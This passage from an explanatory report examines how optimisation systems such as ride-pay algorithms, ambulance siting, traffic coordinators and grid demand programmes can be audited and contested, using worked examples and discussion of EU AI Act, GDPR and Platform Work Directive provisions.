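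In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International took the dispute to court in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Oxera, a consultancy the organisation hired, estimated that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. That period starts two years before the change Binns and colleagues studied, so the estimate doesn't confirm their results. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

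### Where to station an ambulance

A public ambulance service has no profit to maximise, and its crews' wages don't depend on which call they answer. It still has to choose whom to reach quickly. Planners often place ambulances to maximise the number of calls they can reach within a target time. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) explains that such models favour densely populated areas and lead to longer response times in rural ones. It also describes a 2014 study that weighed the usual goal against three alternatives:

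- minimise the longest distance from an area outside the target to its nearest station
- minimise the number of rural areas outside the target
- minimise the number of areas of any kind outside the target.

An invented example shows how much the choice of objective matters. A town has one ambulance in the centre and can place a second. The first reaches three suburbs in 10 minutes, two villages in 20 and a remote valley in 40. The target response time is 8 minutes. Each suburb has ten calls a week, each village three and the valley one. Any area the second ambulance covers gets a 5-minute response.

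| Second ambulance | Extra calls within the target | Areas outside it | Rural areas outside it | Longest response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the suburbs | 30 | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| Between the villages | 6 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| In the valley | 1 | 5 | 2 | 20 |

Maximising calls within the target puts the ambulance in the suburbs. So does minimising the number of areas left out, but only because the planners divided the suburbs into three. If they had drawn the suburbs as one area, that objective would have put the ambulance in the villages. Counting only rural areas also puts it in the villages. Minimising the longest response puts it in the valley, but then 29 other calls a week miss the target when they would have met it.

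Another defect of the usual goal is that a target treats a 9-minute response as no better than a 40-minute one. The service gets no credit for reaching the valley in 20 minutes, but full credit for cutting a suburb's wait from 10 minutes to 5. If planners counted minutes saved instead, the suburbs would still come first, but with 150 minutes saved a week against 95 for the villages. If the harm of waiting grows with the square of the waiting time, the villages come first.

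Moving the ambulance around is another possibility. Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*, developed methods for sharing ambulances fairly over a series of days. In one of their small examples, a resource does twice as much good for one group as for another. Giving the first group one turn in three and the second group two makes their total benefits equal, but their combined benefit is a third less than if the first group had the resource every time.

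The method lets officials limit how inefficient any single day may be, but a strict limit could rule out the second group's turns altogether. Another restriction is that a service doesn't want to relocate many ambulances every day.

Geography can make equal benefit impossible, however the service arranges the turns. In another of Lodi and colleagues' examples, one of three groups gets three-quarters of the full benefit even when the resource goes to another group, as a town centre might when the ambulance is in a nearby suburb. The other two groups benefit only from their own turns. Even if those two split all the turns equally, each gets half the full benefit, while the first group still gets three-quarters.

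Taking turns also does less for patients than for couriers. Omar can make up for a bad Monday with a good Tuesday, because he mostly cares about his income over the week. A rota gives people in different areas a more equal chance of a quick response before anyone knows who will fall ill, but someone whose heart stops on Monday gains nothing if the ambulance moves closer on Tuesday.

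## How the people affected can audit and contest the system

A courier who keeps getting the worst orders doesn't know whether the software made a mistake or did what the company wanted. An auditor can tell only by comparing the results with a written statement of the objective. An objective such as "reduce congestion" is too vague for this, because plans that treat people very differently can all meet it.

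### What the operator has to write down

A statement that an outsider can check has to settle at least five things.

| What to specify | Possible entry in the detour example | Effect of a different entry |
|---|---|---|
| Whose costs count | The 1,000 drivers | Counting people who live beside the detour could turn the saving into a loss |
| The weights | Every minute counts the same | Weighting minutes by what drivers would pay sends lower earners on the detour first |
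| The cap on losses | 10 minutes per driver per day | A cap of 9 minutes rules out every detour |
| The baseline | 20 minutes, the trip at user equilibrium | Against the 15-minute direct trip, a detour costs 15 minutes instead of 10 |
| The period | One year | A plan that passes over a year may fail on every single day |

The baseline is the easiest entry to manipulate because the operator has to estimate it. Nobody can observe the 20-minute trip while the plan is running. If the operator claims that everyone would otherwise spend 25 minutes, a detour appears to add 5 minutes instead of 10, and the plan appears to save 6,250 minutes a day instead of 1,250. The operator should therefore record how it measured the baseline and when it will measure it again.

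Auditors also need a dated record of every change to the objective and who approved it. Without one, they may check traffic data from March against the rule in force in October.

### One rota, two verdicts

If the coordinator rotates the detour among four groups of 250 drivers over a year of 240 working days, each driver takes it 60 times. An auditor could compare this rotation with a fixed list that sends the same 250 drivers every day.

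| Plan | On any one day | Over 240 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rota | 250 drivers lose 10 minutes each | Every driver gains 5 hours |
| Fixed list | 250 drivers lose 10 minutes each | 250 drivers lose 40 hours each and 750 gain 20 hours each |

If the city's rule is that nobody may lose more than 5 minutes, the rota fails a daily audit but passes a yearly one, even though both audits use the same records. A daily audit also can't distinguish the rota from the fixed list.

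A yearly audit has the opposite weakness. The coordinator could send each group on the detour for 60 working days (12 weeks) in a row without changing the yearly totals. A city could guard against both problems by limiting each day's loss and keeping a running total for each driver.

The right period depends on whether a later gain can make up for an earlier loss, as it can for time lost on the road but not for a freezing night without power.

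### Switching the system on and off

A switchback experiment, like the one Google ran in ten cities, is the most direct way to learn what a coordinator causes. But an operator that tests its own system also decides what to publish. An auditor needs control over the main steps:

1. Before the test, the auditor announces what it will measure and which groups it will compare.
2. The auditor chooses at random the days on which the system will be on.
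3. The operator runs the system on those days and the agreed baseline on the others.
4. The auditor collects the data and compares the two kinds of day, including on streets that receive diverted traffic.

Small effects take a long time to detect. Suppose weather and other chance events make the average trip time vary from day to day with a standard deviation of one minute. A common rule of thumb is that a difference should be at least twice its standard error before anyone treats it as real. The detour plan's saving of 1.25 minutes would meet that standard after about 5 days of each kind. A saving of 13 seconds, which Google's experiment reported for a half-hour trip, would take about 170 days of each kind. Analysts can shorten the wait by comparing many roads and adjusting for the weather.

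A single side street has much less traffic to measure than the whole city, so a test can establish a small benefit for the city while finding "no significant harm" on a street where the harm is larger than that benefit. An auditor should report how large a loss the test could have missed.

Switchbacks also miss induced demand and other slow changes. They would not suit a power emergency either, since nobody should withhold protection at random from homes in danger. An operator that knows the test dates can also run a gentler plan on those days. Volkswagen similarly fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

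### Breaking the results down

The citywide average can improve while conditions in one part of the city get worse. Suppose half the drivers in the detour example live in the north and half in the south, and the coordinator diverts 50 northerners and 200 southerners.

| Area | Drivers diverted | Average trip before (minutes) | Average trip after |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 of 500 | 20 | 16.5 |
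| South | 200 of 500 | 20 | 21 |
| Whole city | 250 of 1,000 | 20 | 18.75 |

The plan saves time overall, but the average southern driver loses a minute. The northern average doesn't show that 50 northerners lose 10 minutes each, so an auditor should also report how many people in each area lose time and how much the worst-off lose.

The auditor has to choose the groups before looking at the results. Someone who tests 100 areas at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about five false alarms even if the plan harms nobody. An operator who can choose the boundaries after seeing the results could also search for ones that make the gap between groups disappear.

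Comparisons by ethnicity or disability require sensitive data that many operators don't hold. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's general law on AI, lets operators process such data to find bias that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. They may use the sensitive data only where other data, including anonymised data, won't work, and they must delete it afterwards. For most systems, though, the regulation doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

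A breakdown shows who lost but not why. The coordinator may have singled out the south, or the only detour may happen to start there. An auditor needs the coordinator's own records to find out which.

### Replaying the decisions

An auditor can rerun a decision if the operator has logged it. The log has to contain the requests, the available options, the predicted travel times, the software version and the resulting choice.

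The auditor first reruns the system on the logged data, using the stated objective. If the results differ from what the operator did, either the log is incomplete or the operator was using another objective. The auditor then changes the objective, perhaps by adding a cap, and sees who would have been treated differently. Researchers did this with past food donations in Pittsburgh before the charity started using its new rule.

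The second step can give badly wrong results for roads. On a normal day under the detour plan, the log records trips of 15 minutes on the direct road and 30 minutes on the detour. An auditor wants to know what would happen if the app gave every driver the fastest route. A simple replay moves the 250 diverted drivers to the direct road, keeps the travel time there at 15 minutes, and gives a total of 15,000 minutes, 3,750 fewer than under the plan. In reality, the direct road would fill up, every trip would take 20 minutes, and the total would be 20,000 minutes, 1,250 more than under the plan.

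The auditor therefore needs a traffic model that recalculates travel times, and someone has to check that model too. Dispatch has a similar problem, because giving a courier a different order changes where that courier will be for the next one. Replays are most reliable for checking whether an operator followed its own rule, since that doesn't require predicting how anyone would react.

A log also omits options that the software never considered. If the operator removed a wealthy neighbourhood from the map of possible detours, every logged choice could still look correct.

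### Measuring from outside

Auditors who can't get any records from the operator can still use satellites, roadside sensors or data that users obtain for themselves, as the British Uber drivers did.

Washington DC is preparing a test of this kind for self-driving cars. The city already receives some data from the companies that run them, but it wants more than company reports and residents' anecdotes. According to Thorpe (2026), in *Washington DC deploys AI to monitor AVs*, the firm AIWaysion will install roadside sensors at two busy intersections. US Ignite, the non-profit helping to run the project, says it will start in January 2027, so there are no results yet.

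The sensors will use computer vision to identify self-driving cars and record their paths. The city's transport department will begin with common causes of crashes, such as turns, and then ask residents which situations make them uneasy. If the cars repeatedly behave in a certain way, the sensors may record human drivers making similar movements so the two can be compared. The department plans to anonymise video clips before sharing them.

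Letting residents help choose what to study is a strength of the project, because a company is unlikely to collect data on a problem it hasn't noticed. But Thorpe reports that the project is for observation, not enforcement, and that the department doesn't expect one local pilot to settle whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The project also covers only two intersections, which can't represent a whole city, and its camera footage can't show what objective a car's software is optimizing.

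Similar sensors could check much of the detour plan. They could count the 250 cars on the long road and time both routes, so the city wouldn't have to trust the operator's figure for the total. But they would have to recognise the same cars from day to day to tell a rota from a fixed list, and the city would then hold a record of residents' movements.

Outside data can also have large gaps. After discarding cloudy images from the four nights of the Texas blackouts, Shah and colleagues had no usable observations for a fifth of the map. Outside data can give people good grounds to demand an operator's records, but it can rarely replace those records.

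### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies and cities originally had to meet these duties from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties apply to systems already in use only after a substantial change, except that public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that installed AI traffic signals in 2026 and did not change their design could therefore wait almost four years to comply.

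The category is also narrow. An AI used only to improve performance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Examples from draft guidelines, published in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, help to show where the line falls:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that analyses traffic flow but doesn't directly change the signals |
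| AI that gives some road users priority at junctions | AI that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid |
| AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on shutting down parts of the grid | AI that warns grid staff of a possible outage as one precaution among several |

A navigation app that only recommends routes probably falls outside the category. The transport industry body ERTICO also reads the new definition as separating route optimisation from safety-critical vehicle functions.

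Even a system inside the category is exempt from the two duties that would help residents most. Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies, before they use most high-risk systems, to identify who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer and how they can complain. This information would be a good start for an audit of a traffic plan, but the European Commission's *Article 27* expressly excludes this category, which contains road traffic and energy supply.

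Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which includes the 2026 amendments, has the same exclusion as Article 27. The amendments to Article 27 simplified the paperwork but kept the exclusion.

The Act therefore deals mainly with traffic system failures. If a system works perfectly but always makes people on the same street wait, the Act gives them no right to an explanation. According to the law firm Steptoe, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, but an unequal distribution of waiting time may not be a breach.

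### Data protection and platform work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people some rights to examine and contest automated decisions. Article 22 restricts an organisation's use of solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest it. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

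AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reads Article 86 of the AI Act as applying only where these older rights don't. For roads and energy, where Article 86 is unavailable, the GDPR may be all a person has. But it fits these cases badly, because a ten-minute detour is unlikely to count as a serious enough effect, and a court might treat the 40 hours a year lost by someone on the fixed list as 240 separate, trivial decisions. Changing a traffic signal also isn't a decision about an identifiable person.

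The GDPR is much more useful to a driver who loses an account. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a company can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the software's output.

The EU's Platform Work Directive should soon give platform workers stronger rights. Companies must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Companies must also consult workers' representatives before changing the systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive requires them to disclose the main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance, which comes close to publishing the weights in an objective function.

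Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Elsewhere, couriers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their country passes its own law. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany, says the directive leaves much of its implementation to member states, so the same courier could have different rights in different countries.

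Regulators can already impose large penalties. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

### What a utility commission can do

In the United States, power customers can turn to state utility commissions, which approve the prices and terms of privately owned utilities and can order them to produce records. Consumer groups and cities can join a case, request documents and question the utility's witnesses, which gives them access to evidence that a satellite can't provide.

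A commission could refuse to approve a thermostat programme unless customers see in plain words whether they can override it. It could also make utilities publish how long each circuit was off after every emergency, so that people can check whether the cuts rotated.

The process favours groups that can pay for lawyers and engineers through months of hearings. Commissions also often have little authority over utilities owned by cities or by their own customers. People served by those utilities may do better to pressure the council or the elected board.

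### Registers that few people may read

Amsterdam and Helsinki each launched a public algorithm register in 2020. An entry explains in plain language what a system does, what data it uses and whom to contact about it. Amsterdam's early entries included software for parking enforcement and for finding illegal holiday rentals.

A register helps only if it includes the systems that matter. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, noted that the first registers covered a limited number of systems and warned that they could encourage "ethics theater". The AI Act has a similar weakness. It creates a public EU database of high-risk systems but requires those for critical infrastructure, such as roads and grids, to be registered nationally instead.

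There is little published evidence that residents use city registers, which is unsurprising, since someone stuck at a red light is unlikely to search a government website for the system's objective function. A notice at the junction or a line in the navigation app would reach more people. To find out whether a register works, cities could count and publish how many complaints mention an entry and how many of those led to a change.

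### Four ways to object

Suppose the coordinator sends Rosa, a home-care worker, on the detour while a patient is waiting for insulin. She could refuse and take the direct road. That solves the problem at once, but only for that morning, and nobody at the city learns why she did it.

She could appeal afterwards and ask to be exempt when she is visiting patients. Appeals work well for correcting mistakes about individuals. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of that group were later cleared. This suggests many workers lost income before anyone corrected the decision, though the survey doesn't establish how often companies make such errors in general.

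The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that people can't challenge a decision made by software unless they know the reasons for it. When appeals succeed, other drivers take on more of the detours. If 50 of the 1,000 drivers win permanent exemptions, the remaining 950 each take about 63 detours a year instead of 60. That increase is small enough to accept for the sake of people with urgent needs, but the city should keep track of the extra detours.

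If Rosa suspects that care workers get more than their share of detours, she will do better with a collective complaint, because several hundred people's trips can establish a pattern that one person's can't. Losses too small to justify individual lawsuits can also add up to a strong case. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled, on a complaint by unions, that Deliveroo's ranking system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A rider acting alone could not easily have seen that the rule applied to everyone.

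All three routes leave the objective in place unless it breaks a law. If Rosa thinks a trip to a patient should count for more than a trip to the shops, she needs the city to change the weights, through a public vote or an elected council. This is the slowest route and the only one that can settle a disagreement about values, but most voters may prefer the present plan.

Designers can make each of these routes easier. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research and collects proposals into a framework for systems that people can dispute throughout their use. These include explanations, interactive control, requests for human review and tools that let outsiders examine a system. The paper doesn't test whether the proposals lead to better decisions.

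In a later study, *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), the same researchers showed 17 civil servants a film about an imaginary city car that residents could challenge. The interviews raised doubts about who would take part, how their objections would fit with existing democratic institutions, and whether cities had the staff to respond. Staffing matters because objections achieve little unless someone has the time and authority to change the software.

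### How many refusals a plan can bear

The main objection to overrides is that self-interested drivers will keep refusing the detour until all 1,000 are back on the direct road and the collective gain is gone.

But many drivers can refuse before a plan reaches that point. If a share r of the 250 diverted drivers refuse, and the coordinator doesn't replace them, the plan keeps 1 − r² of its saving. The first refusals barely reduce the saving because the coordinator has balanced the two roads so that a driver who refuses gains about 15 minutes and adds about 15 minutes in total to the other drivers' trips.

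Drivers who cooperate are less well protected. The last column shows the average trip for someone who takes the detour every fourth day and never refuses.

| Share of detours refused | Share of the saving kept | Average trip for a driver who never refuses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.75 |
| 10% | 99% | 19.1 |
| 20% | 96% | 19.5 |
| One-third | 89% | 20 |
| Half | 75% | 20.6 |
| All other drivers' detours | 0% | 22.5 |

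Once drivers refuse more than a third of detours, those who always cooperate are worse off than they would be without a coordinator. The plan would still achieve almost nine-tenths of its possible savings, so a city that tracked only total savings would see little wrong.

A fixed allowance would prevent this. Each driver could refuse 12 of the year's 60 detours without giving a reason. If the refusals were spread evenly, the plan would keep 96 per cent of its saving. Drivers who used the whole allowance would gain almost five hours a year, and those who never refused would still gain two. If everyone refused on the same days, the detour would be empty on a fifth of working days, but the plan would still keep 80 per cent of its saving. Medical emergencies shouldn't count against the allowance, and drivers who exceed it could pay the toll worth 15 minutes of their time.

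Small shortfalls matter more on a power grid, because a utility that falls slightly short of the reduction it needs may have to cut off a whole circuit. It can allow for overrides by enrolling more customers. If it needs 22 megawatts, each air conditioner frees 1 kilowatt, and a fifth of customers override the setting, it has to enrol 27,500 homes instead of 22,000. It then pays 5,500 extra rebates so that people can refuse. The utility should base that calculation on the hottest days, when the most people will want their cooling back at once.
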